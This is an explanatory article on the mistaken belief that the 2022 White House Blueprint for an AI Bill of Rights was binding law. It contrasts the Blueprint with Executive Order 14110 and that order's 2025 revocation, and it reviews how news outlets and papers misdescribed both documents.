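# The mistaken belief that the US "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" was law

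## What the Blueprint was, and what makes a government document law

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper, a document that sets out analysis or proposals and has no binding force by itself. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it on 4 October 2022 to propose five protections for people affected by decisions that AI and other software make. The Blueprint was never law. Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation and no president signed it as an order, so nobody could repeal it as law. OSTP itself called it non-binding in a legal disclaimer near the front. Writers have since called it a bill, a regulation and a set of rights that Americans hold, which can easily lead readers to believe that a later administration repealed it.

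Readers also confuse the Blueprint with Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI ("the 2023 order"), a separate document that did direct federal agencies. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The two documents overlap in subject. *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), a white paper from ATARC, a nonprofit that works with government on technology, treats the order as an extension of the Blueprint's recommendations.

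### The kinds of document and their force

A government document is binding if it imposes a duty that someone has the legal authority to enforce. That depends on who made it and under what power, not on its title. The main kinds of document are listed below in roughly descending order of legal force.

| Kind of document | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone its terms cover, including private companies | Privacy Act of 1974 |
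| Agency regulation | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | Whoever the statute lets the agency regulate | The risk-based pricing rule for lenders |
| Executive order | The president | Mainly federal agencies and officials | Executive Order 13960 of 2020, on agencies' own use of AI |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | The March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI |
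| White paper | Any office that chooses to write one | Nobody | The Blueprint |

The table leaves out bills because a bill is only a proposal that Congress has not yet passed. The word has an older meaning in "bill of rights", a formal list, so the Blueprint's title does not imply that there was a bill in Congress.

Two examples from the upper rows, the Privacy Act and the pricing rule, show how binding law works in practice. The Blueprint cited both as existing protections. Under the Privacy Act, a person can sue a federal agency that breaks the act's rules on personal records, and a court can order the agency to correct the record or, in some cases, pay damages. That is an enforceable right, meaning a claim that a person can take to a court or agency and win. The pricing rule requires lenders to tell borrowers either their credit score or that they are getting worse terms because of their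 credit report. A lender that ignores this rule breaks the law, but ignoring the Blueprint is illegal only if doing so also breaks some other law.

Executive orders are harder to classify. An order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. President Truman relied in part on his constitutional role as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. In April 2020, President Trump acted to keep meat and poultry plants running under the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct contracts and supplies for national defense.

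An order without such authority has no legal force. In 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because no statute or constitutional provision authorized it and the power to make laws belongs to Congress. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Under that test, a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorization, uncertain where Congress is silent, and weakest against Congress's expressed or implied will.

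Calling an executive order "a law" is imprecise but has some basis. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* says that under certain circumstances an order can have the same effect as a federal law. Agencies have to follow a valid order. But Congress doesn't vote on it, it mostly directs officials rather than the public, and, as Richards noted, a later president can generally revoke it, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The Blueprint, however, was a white paper, which has no legal force.

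OSTP could not have made the Blueprint binding by itself. Congress created the office by statute in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, and it also coordinates science policy among agencies and helps OMB review federal research budgets. According to Richards, some executive orders begin with an agency that wants the whole executive branch to adopt a policy but cannot bind other agencies itself. OSTP was in a similar position in 2022. To turn the Blueprint's principles into duties for federal agencies, it would have needed the president to sign an order or OMB to issue a memorandum. Duties for private companies would have required action by Congress or by a regulator with power over those companies.

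### From magazine article to white paper

The project began with an article in the magazine *Wired* by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson, his deputy. Lander and Nelson (2021), in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, recalled that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and argued that the country now needed another to guard against powerful technologies. They offered four possible rights for discussion:

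- to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights or civil liberties;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community;
- to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

They wrote that listing rights was "just a first step" and suggested how government might protect those rights. Federal agencies could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them. The government could require its contractors to use technologies that adhered to the list. Congress, regulators and states could fill gaps with new laws and regulations. Each of these measures could make a principle binding on someone, but OSTP could not carry out any of them alone. The article is therefore good evidence that they wanted enforceable rights and knew a list would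 not create any.

The Blueprint borrowed its name from the constitutional Bill of Rights but lacks its legal force. The Bill of Rights is the first ten amendments, which Congress proposed and the states ratified by 1791. It is supreme law, and courts strike down statutes that conflict with it. It restrains government and mostly does not apply to private companies. Lander and Nelson wanted to protect people from technology whether a police department or a mortgage lender was using it. Their "AI bill of rights" would have regulated private business more than the original does, and that normally requires a statute.

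Lander and Nelson published the article on 8 October 2021. The next day Axios, in *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"* (2021), accurately described OSTP's new effort as a fact-finding mission. Over the following year OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions, on subjects from criminal justice to healthcare. It asked the public for information on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, and received 130 responses. Two listening sessions drew more than 300 people, and officials met with groups as varied as Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. When agencies make regulations, they take public comments on a proposed rule that they have the power to make final. OSTP had no proposed rule and no power to impose one on companies, though from outside its consultation might have looked like the public-comment stage of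 a regulation.

Lander had left office by the time the document appeared, and Nelson had been running OSTP in the interim. In 2021 the two had promised to develop a "bill of rights", but a year later OSTP published a *blueprint* for one, which is a plan for something that does not yet exist. The launch announcement, a post on the White House website titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, fits that reading. In it, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) described five protections to which everyone in America "should be entitled." They intended the document to serve as a checklist for project managers developing AI products, a set of questions for parents to ask school administrators, and a text that policymakers "can codify" into law, which suggests that it was not law already.

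According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), senior officials said that day that they expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the health department looking at AI in healthcare and the housing department investigating algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. Those departments would have had to act under powers that they already held or that Congress later gave them, since a white paper could not grant any.

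### The five principles

Each principle opens with the words "You should," the language of recommendation, and OSTP illustrated each with cases of software that had gone wrong.

The first principle, safe and effective systems, calls for testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards, with the option of not using a system that fails. One of OSTP's examples was a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of hospitals had installed. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms tired out staff.

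In the section on algorithmic discrimination protections, OSTP asked designers and users of software to check for unjustified differences in how it treats people by race, sex, age or other legally protected traits. One example was a hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain."

The data privacy principle would limit data collection to what is strictly necessary for a particular purpose and give people a say over how others use their data. OSTP described a department store that concluded from shopping data that a teenage girl was pregnant. Her father found out from the maternity advertisements the store sent to her house.

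Notice and explanation means people should know when an automated system is in use and why it produced its result. An older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded home care, and the client's lawyer could not find out why. The lawyer learned only from a witness at a court hearing that the state had adopted a new algorithm to decide who was eligible.

The last principle, human alternatives, consideration and fallback, is that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a person "where appropriate," and to reach someone who can fix a mistake. For example, Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative, so many people could not get their benefits.

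These are serious harms, and some may have been unlawful under statutes that predate the Blueprint. The hiring tool is the most likely example, since federal law has long prohibited sex discrimination in employment. But an applicant would sue under that law, and the Blueprint would add no separate ground for the claim.

### Scope and the technical companion

Under OSTP's two-part test, the principles should cover automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how policy is carried out, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage.

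This test covers much more than AI. A simple formula for scoring prospective tenants would qualify, even without machine learning. OSTP's examples include ankle monitors, license plate readers, credit scoring, software that matches signatures on ballots, and controls for the electrical grid. The second half of the test narrows it most, but it depends on the word "meaningfully," which OSTP did not define. A white paper can leave the word undefined, but a regulator trying to enforce the same test would soon have had to decide which effects counted as meaningful.

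The principles themselves take up three pages. The technical companion, a handbook called *From Principles to Practice*, takes up about forty more. For each principle, OSTP explained why it matters, what people should expect of automated systems, and how it can be put into practice. The expectations are very specific. For example, developers should compare a system's performance with that of the human procedure it would replace, and organizations that offer human review should publish average and maximum waiting times. OSTP described these expectations as a starting point for further standards, which others would have to write and adapt to each sector, but a reader who opened the document at one of these pages could easily take it for a rulebook.

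Under the third heading, the companion describes some binding law, none of it made by OSTP. A 2019 Idaho statute requires any tool for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial to first be "shown to be free of bias" against legally protected groups. Illinois requires private companies to give people written notice before collecting their biometric data. Executive Order 13960 directs certain federal agencies to follow nine principles in their own use of AI, outside national security and defense. OSTP offered these as examples of its principles at work, and acknowledged that some of the other protections it proposed would require new legislation or changes in policy and practice.

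## What the legal texts say

### The Blueprint's disclaimer

In the Blueprint's six-paragraph legal disclaimer, OSTP ruled out nearly every way the document might have had legal effect. OSTP called the Blueprint "non-binding" and added that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy." A non-binding document can still be policy if an administration has committed itself to it and expects officials to act on it. Disclaiming policy status is odd for a document that officials launched on the White House website, but it means the text contradicts even the milder claim that the Blueprint was official policy, though not law.

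OSTP also wrote that the Blueprint does not change existing laws, regulations, policies or international agreements, or "direct an interpretation" of any of them. Agencies often publish their interpretation of a statute they enforce, and judges sometimes give it weight, but this disclaimer means the Blueprint cannot be treated as such an interpretation. A lawyer could still quote the Blueprint to a judge, as lawyers quote law review articles, but the judge would be free to ignore it.

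According to the disclaimer, the Blueprint binds neither federal agencies nor the public, so it "does not require compliance" with its principles. OSTP had reason to mention agencies, since OMB's memoranda do bind them. The Blueprint also states that adopting its principles "may not meet the requirements" of existing law, so a company could follow the entire technical companion and still break a statute.

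OSTP wrote that the principles do not prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing, national security and intelligence work. It accepted that the police might need to adjust or omit notice to protect their sources and methods, and it pointed to the AI principles that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies already had. This is a large exception for a document named after the Bill of Rights, which exists mainly to restrain government.

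According to the final paragraph, the Blueprint does not create "any legal right, benefit, or defense, substantive or procedural," that any party could enforce against the United States, its officials "or any other person." In American legal usage, "person" normally includes companies. Someone treated badly by an agency's or a bank's algorithm therefore could not sue or demand a hearing on the basis of the Blueprint. OSTP added that it was not waiving sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent.

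Presidents put almost the same sentence about rights at the end of executive orders, including the 2023 order and the one that revoked it, and those orders still bound federal agencies. That sentence alone therefore cannot show that a document has no legal force. The clauses on compliance and government policy are better evidence, because a president who wants agencies to obey an order does not tell them compliance is optional.

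### Protections that exist without the Blueprint

OSTP acknowledged that some of what the Blueprint describes was already law. Its examples include civil rights laws, safety rules for medical devices, privacy laws for particular sectors or groups of people, and limits on government surveillance, searches and seizures. It also noted that some courts had extended long-standing statutory protections to new technologies.

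These protections do not depend on the Blueprint or its current status. If OSTP had withdrawn the Blueprint the day after publishing it, employers would still have had the same duty not to discriminate, and the police would still have needed a warrant in the same cases. A person who claims a right not to be discriminated against by an algorithm may well be correct, but the right comes from a civil rights statute.

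OSTP did not separate the principles that restated existing law from those that went beyond it, and it cited laws only as examples. The principle on discrimination overlaps heavily with existing statutes, but the proposal that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a human has much less basis in law. Both begin with "You should," so readers cannot tell the difference from the wording. OSTP also acknowledged that complying with existing law might sometimes require exceptions to the principles.

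### What the 2023 order required

The 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), begins with President Biden invoking the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States," and most of the rest is instructions. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, many with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions could manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, the Labor Department had 180 days to publish best practices for employers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely.

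The order did not bind every federal agency. Section 3(a) excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of "agency." Biden "encouraged" them to use their existing powers, but they could decline.

The part that came closest to a law for private companies was section 4.2(a). It told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as AI models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that made it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Companies had to report:

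- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior and other flaws.

Section 4.2(b) set interim reporting thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report where those clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

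Few companies were near these figures at first. Harris and Jaikaran noted in April 2024 that the threshold was higher than the computing power behind most models then in use, and cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just under it. The Blueprint was mainly about ordinary businesses, such as those that bought software to sort job applications or set insurance prices, and these had nothing to report.

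Biden mentioned the Blueprint once in the order's statement of principles, in section 2(d), as one of the "important steps that have already been taken" on AI and civil rights. This mention did not make the white paper binding, because it did not instruct agencies to follow it. Some of the Blueprint's practices did become binding on agencies, but only through an OMB memorandum that the order called for.

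### What the 2023 order left out

The order required companies above the threshold to tell the government about their models and test results, but they did not need permission to train or sell those models. The order also did not ban private companies from using AI for any particular purpose.

Several provisions that sound like regulations instructed officials to start writing them. Under section 4.2(c), for instance, the Secretary of Commerce had to *propose* regulations requiring American cloud computing companies to report when foreign customers trained certain large models. A proposed regulation imposes no duty until the agency makes it final. Under section 4.3, officials likewise had to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids, but the mandate itself would have required later "regulatory or other appropriate action."

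The order also gave individuals no right to sue. Section 13(c) provides that the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural," that a party can enforce against the government or anyone else. If the Labor Department had missed its deadline for the best practices, the president could have demanded an explanation, but a worker could not have sued to enforce it.

### The revocation

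President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 executive orders and presidential memoranda, including the 2023 order as item (ggg) but not the Blueprint. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for AI developers. The Blueprint had imposed no comparable requirements.

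Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything agencies have done under it. Trump addressed those actions three days later in a second order, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. Section 5(a) required three presidential advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions "taken pursuant to" the 2023 order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy, or propose doing so. The Blueprint falls outside that review because OSTP published it almost 13 months before Biden signed the 2023 order.

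According to its first section, Executive Order 14179 "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives," which a reader could wrongly take to include the Blueprint. The later sections do not revoke any document by name. They concern the 2023 order, which Trump had already revoked, and two OMB memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which OMB had 60 days to revise. The administration identified the memoranda by number because agencies would otherwise have had to keep following them. No agency had to follow the Blueprint, so there was no similar reason to name it.

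Executive Order 14148 also called for a review of actions taken under any of the orders on its list, and the Blueprint might have come under that review. The list includes Executive Order 13985, Biden's January 2021 order on racial equity, and OSTP had described the Blueprint as "fully consistent" with that order. An official could perhaps have argued that the Blueprint was an action taken under it, though being consistent with an order is not the same as carrying it out. Even then, a review would only have allowed officials to rescind the Blueprint later.

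No later rescission of the Blueprint is known. Trump revoked 18 more Biden-era actions on 14 March 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), but the Blueprint was not among them either. The Conference Board, a business research group, described documents such as the Blueprint as "likely no longer operative" in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. That is reasonable if it means the new administration would not promote the Blueprint's principles, but it is misleading as a legal description because the Blueprint had never been legally operative.

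The Blueprint disappeared from the live White House website, which may have looked like a repeal. Each new administration takes over the website, and the National Archives preserves the old pages. The Blueprint is now on an archived site, under a banner calling it historical material "frozen in time." The Biden White House's pages were generally archived this way, whatever their legal status. The Conference Board noted that Trump's order had not repealed a Biden order meant to ease the construction of data centers. That order remained in force after its web page was archived, because a president revokes an order by signing another document. The nearest equivalent for a white paper would be a notice of withdrawal from OSTP, and even that would not change anyone's legal duties.

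| | The Blueprint | The 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | OSTP | President Biden |
| Date | 4 October 2022 | 30 October 2023 |
| Whom it bound | Nobody | Federal agencies other than independent regulators; through the Commerce Department, developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters |
| Enforcement | None | The president's authority over agencies; the Defense Production Act for company reports |
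| Present status | On the archived Biden White House website, with no known formal withdrawal | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large private company, and screening software rejects her before anyone reads her application. The software marks down résumés containing the word "women's," like the hiring tool that OSTP described. Her legal position depends on when this happens, but the Blueprint has very little effect on it.

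In November 2022, the Blueprint was a month old. It recommended that a company test its software for discrimination, tell people when it uses the software on them, and give them a way to reach a person who can reconsider the decision. Someone could quote these recommendations in a letter, but the company could ignore the letter because the Blueprint was not binding. President Biden had not yet issued the 2023 executive order on AI.

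Her enforceable right comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on sex, race and some other traits. She could claim intentional discrimination, but this would be difficult to prove if the company's managers did not know how the software worked. She could instead claim disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* explains that employers may not use procedures that look neutral but unintentionally discriminate against a protected group. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*.

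Such a claim has up to three stages. She must first show that the software screens out women disproportionately. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. The company must then prove that the screening is related to the job and necessary for its business. If it does, she can still win by showing that the company refused to adopt an equally useful method that excluded fewer women.

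Before suing, she has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII against private employers. The EEOC can investigate, try to settle the matter, sue the company or give her a letter that allows her to sue. Her biggest problem may be finding out that software rejected her. The Blueprint's principle of notice and explanation addresses this problem, but no general federal law requires a private employer to tell her.

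In November 2024, the 2023 order is in force and deals with hiring in two places. Section 6(b) called for voluntary best practices for employers from the Labor Department. Section 7.3(a) gave the department a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire. If the company has government contracts, she could point to that guidance as evidence of what a careful employer does. But section 13(c) prevents her from suing under the order, and the reporting duty for powerful models doesn't apply to a résumé screener, which is far below the threshold. Her Title VII claim is the same as it was two years earlier, and the Blueprint still has no legal effect.

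By December 2026, Trump has revoked the order, and the Blueprint is in an archive. Neither change has taken away a right that the applicant could have enforced in court. The important change is at the EEOC. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported from an internal memo that in September 2025 the agency planned to close nearly all pending charges based only on disparate impact and send workers letters allowing them to sue. A worker then has 90 days to file in federal court. Franczek, a law firm, reported that the EEOC would no longer investigate such charges. If the applicant files one today, she should therefore expect to find and pay for her own lawyer and experts, which may be hard for someone who has just been turned down for a job. If her charge also alleges intentional discrimination, the EEOC can still investigate that part.

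She can still bring the disparate-impact claim herself. *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025), from the law firm Venable, points out that neither the EEOC's memo nor the executive order behind it changed the case law that recognizes such claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional as currently interpreted. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterizes the standard of proof and misreads the statute, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the judge who would hear her case.

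The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, she would lose a convenient benchmark, but she could still prove the disparity with other statistics.

Job applicants are using existing law to challenge screening software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells AI-powered human resources software. He alleged that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company must face claims that its software had unlawfully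 screened out applicants at other companies.

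## How the documents were described

### Accurate reports in October 2022

Several news outlets described the Blueprint correctly in the week it came out, so the press as a whole is not to blame for the belief that it was law. On launch day, CNN's *The White House released an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) reported that the guidelines were "not binding in any way," and Axios wrote that the principles "don't carry the force of law." According to The Record's *White House releases AI 'bill of rights' blueprint, calling for privacy protections*, they "are not enforceable." Two days later, Jennifer Conrad wrote in *Wired* that the document was a white paper without the force of law and could not constrain large technology companies. Mind Matters quoted this passage in *Does the White House AI Bill of Rights Amount To Anything?*, a roundup of the coverage.

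Two advocacy groups also assumed that the binding protections were still to come. In statements that CNN quoted, ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union urged the administration to "make the promises of the Bill of Rights blueprint a reality," and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, said that agencies' work would be more effective if it rested on a comprehensive federal privacy law. CNN also reported that no federal law specifically regulated AI.

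The headlines were less careful than the articles. CNN and *Wired* left out the word "Blueprint," and so did Melissa Heikkilä's headline in *MIT Technology Review*, "The White House just unveiled a new AI Bill of Rights." The Record kept the word. Someone who saw only CNN's headline would have learned that the White House had released a bill of rights, but would have had to open the article to learn that it wasn't binding.

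### A white paper described as a bill

The clearest error in the press is the headline "White House unveils AI bill." Tech Newsday published the article on 6 October 2022, and the trade publication IT World Canada ran the same text under the same headline. The article introduces the five principles with the words "According to the draft law." There was no draft law, because nobody had put the Blueprint before Congress.

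The mistake probably began with a shortened name. The article lists *Technology Review* as a source, and its first sentence describes President Biden unveiling "a new AI Bill of Rights," much like Heikkilä's headline. Shortening that name to "AI Bill" to fit a headline makes a list of rights sound like legislation. In the final paragraph, the writer acknowledged that the Blueprint "does not outline concrete enforcement actions," which a careful reader would have found hard to reconcile with the headline. Calling the Blueprint a draft law is a smaller error than calling it a law, since a draft is not in force either. But a reader who remembers a White House AI bill from 2022 could easily assume that Congress later passed it.

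*RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2023), a paper for a major computing conference, went further. It stated that the United States "has recently passed a blueprint of the AI Bill of Rights" and began the next sentence with "This bill comprises." This is a clear error, because no legislature voted on the Blueprint. Just before this passage, the paper described the European Union's AI Act as expected to become law in 2024, so by its account the United States had legislated first.

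The mistake did little damage to their research. They drew up 22 guidelines for people who build AI and checked them against the EU AI Act and international technical standards, so the guidelines did not depend on the Blueprint's legal status. They worked for Nokia in Britain and Finland, and IT World Canada is also outside the United States. Writers in other countries may be less familiar with what a White House office can do, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

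### Proposed rights described as existing rights

The Blueprint's title encourages a different mistake, the belief that Americans already hold the five protections. In *US Releases an AI Bill of Rights*, a commentary on the legal news site JURIST, Lance Eliot wrote that the name was an attempt to "leverage the revered nature of the Bill of Rights" to attract public attention. He thought this could be acceptable if it got society to engage with the subject. He also listed the document's weaknesses, starting with "Not legally enforceable and completely non-binding." His own worry about the name was that people might think the document gave rights to AI systems.

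*Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* criticizes the "Bill of Rights analogy" for a different reason, because it presumes that one set of norms can protect people wherever AI is used. The constitutional Bill of Rights applies throughout government, whereas a person's protections against automated decisions depend heavily on the sector and the state. Someone who takes the analogy literally might wrongly expect the same right to a human decision from a bank, a hospital and an employer.

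People also quickly began dropping "Blueprint" from the title. Two weeks after the launch, the White House (2022) published 20 reactions from politicians, companies and advocacy groups. Seven of them contain the phrase "AI Bill of Rights," or the equivalent hashtag, without "Blueprint." Most of these people were probably just saving space. Consumer Reports used the short name and in the same statement asked Congress to "codify these recommendations into law." A year later, the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *President Biden Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) referred to the White House's "AI Bill of Rights" but immediately described it as "non-binding, voluntary principles."

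The short name is therefore ambiguous rather than wrong, and it misleads mainly when a writer uses it without explanation. The online encyclopedia article *Regulation of artificial intelligence in the United States* says that President Biden "unveiled a new AI Bill of Rights" outlining five protections that Americans "should have." The sentence nearly matches the opening sentence of the IT World Canada article. "Should have" is accurate, but the sentence credits the president with a document that OSTP published, and it directly follows an account of a Senate bill in an article about regulation. A reader could reasonably take the Blueprint for another official measure of the same kind.

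When the White House introduced the reactions, it repeated its launch-day wording that everyone in America "should be entitled" to the protections. *Patient safety and healthcare quality of U.S. laboratory developed tests (LDTs)*, a paper in a medical journal, states that the Blueprint "stipulates five anchor protections that all Americans are entitled to." Changing "should be" to "are" turns a proposal into a false statement about the law. The paper may mean a moral entitlement, since it goes on to list what all Americans "should be" protected from, but "stipulates" suggests a legal one, because the word is used of contracts and statutes. A patient who read that sentence after getting a wrong result from a genetic test might look to the Blueprint for a remedy, which it does not provide.

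"Should" is easy to misread even when writers quote it correctly. "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems" is a recommendation to whoever builds the systems, but in everyday English, "you should get a refund" often means that existing rules entitle you to one. "Must" can cause similar trouble. In one of the 20 reactions on the White House's page, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center praised "core principles that must be met to ensure AI systems serve the public interest." He was describing what it would take to reach a goal, but someone skimming the page might see a legal requirement.

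### Guidance described as regulation

Writers on AI policy often group the Blueprint with regulations. In *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues explained to developers how existing research could help them follow the Blueprint's five principles. They referred to its "regulatory guidelines," placed it with the EU AI Act among "regulatory frameworks," and offered starting points for "a practitioner who wants to comply with regulation."

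One of the four authors, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is a former OSTP official. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says he helped develop the Blueprint, so he is very unlikely to have thought it was binding. The authors seem to have used "regulatory" loosely, for any government text about how people should build AI, and elsewhere they wrote more accurately that the Blueprint "outlines principles." Their phrase "regulatory guidelines" is ambiguous, but "comply with regulation" is harder to defend in a guide to the Blueprint, because a developer could conclude from it that their company had a legal duty to follow the principles.

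*Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, a medical review, includes the Blueprint and a World Health Organization report on ethics among its examples of "a rapidly evolving set of regulations" that the authors expected governing bodies to formalize within three years. They were right that these documents were not yet regulations, but wrong to treat the Blueprint as a draft of one. It was a finished white paper with no later stage at which it would take effect.

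Other researchers have avoided the problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the Blueprint and the 2023 order in separate rows of a table of American policies. The Blueprint's entry is "Nonbinding and not a source of legal authority," with a note that it creates no approval requirement or penalty. The order's entry gives the reporting duty for developers and the date the order was revoked. The Blueprint belongs in surveys of AI regulation as background, and this table shows that scholars can include it without suggesting that it is a regulation.

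### Confusion with the 2023 order

Loose descriptions of the 2023 order are more forgivable, because the order did have legal force. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the revoked document as "a 2023 executive order." The next day, the headline of Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden’s AI Safety Law* (2025) called it a law. The article's first sentence called it an executive order, but the article later included it among "78 revoked laws." The headline is only imprecise, but "78 revoked laws" is an error, because none of the 78 was a statute.

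Politicians also described the order as if it were a law. In its 2024 platform, quoted by Tech.co, the Republican Party promised to "repeal" Biden's order, using a verb that normally applies to statutes. TechRadar's *Trump revokes AI risk regulation in day one executive order* is less misleading. In everyday speech, "regulation" can mean any government control over an industry, and the order did make some companies report to the government. It was not an agency regulation in the legal sense, but the title would not have misled most readers about what had happened.

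A description can also be out of date. In April 2025, *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025) discussed the 2023 order under the heading "Current AI Regulations," three months after President Trump revoked it. That part may well have been written before January, but anyone who relied on it in April would still have been wrong about which rules were in force.

None of these descriptions involves the Blueprint. Some online accounts of the 2023 order wrongly date the Blueprint to 2023 as well, which makes the two documents easier to confuse. They then look like parts of one package, and a reader who believes they are would expect a single revocation to have ended both.

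Commentary on the revocation can also give the impression that the Blueprint had legal force. The Conference Board's remark that the Blueprint was "likely no longer operative" appeared in a summary of the order's repeal, which implies that the repeal had ended the Blueprint too. *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*, from the law firm Taft, told clients to expect further repeals and gave as an example that the "US AI Bill of Rights" had "been removed from the White House website." The document had been removed, but that was not a repeal. Taft's next example was Executive Order 13960, on agencies' own use of AI, which a president could revoke. Listing the two together implies that they had the same status.

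The post *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* is more careful. It describes the revocation as the end of "the first era of federal AI regulation" and then the Blueprint as the most influential of the Biden administration's "AI guidance documents." "Guidance" is accurate, though a hurried reader might still conclude that the Blueprint had ended along with the order.

None of these writers stated outright that Trump revoked the "AI Bill of Rights." Taft came closest, but named the 2023 order as the document that Trump had revoked. A reader could still wrongly conclude that there was a law to revoke from three roughly true statements: the White House had an AI bill of rights, Trump revoked Biden's AI policy, and the bill of rights then disappeared from the website.

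### State bills with the same name

In 2026 Florida legislators considered an actual bill with a similar name, SB 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." According to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*, the version that the state senate passed would have required parental consent before minors used AI companion chatbots, made companies tell users when they were dealing with an AI system, restricted some uses of AI-generated likenesses, and limited government contracts with certain AI vendors.

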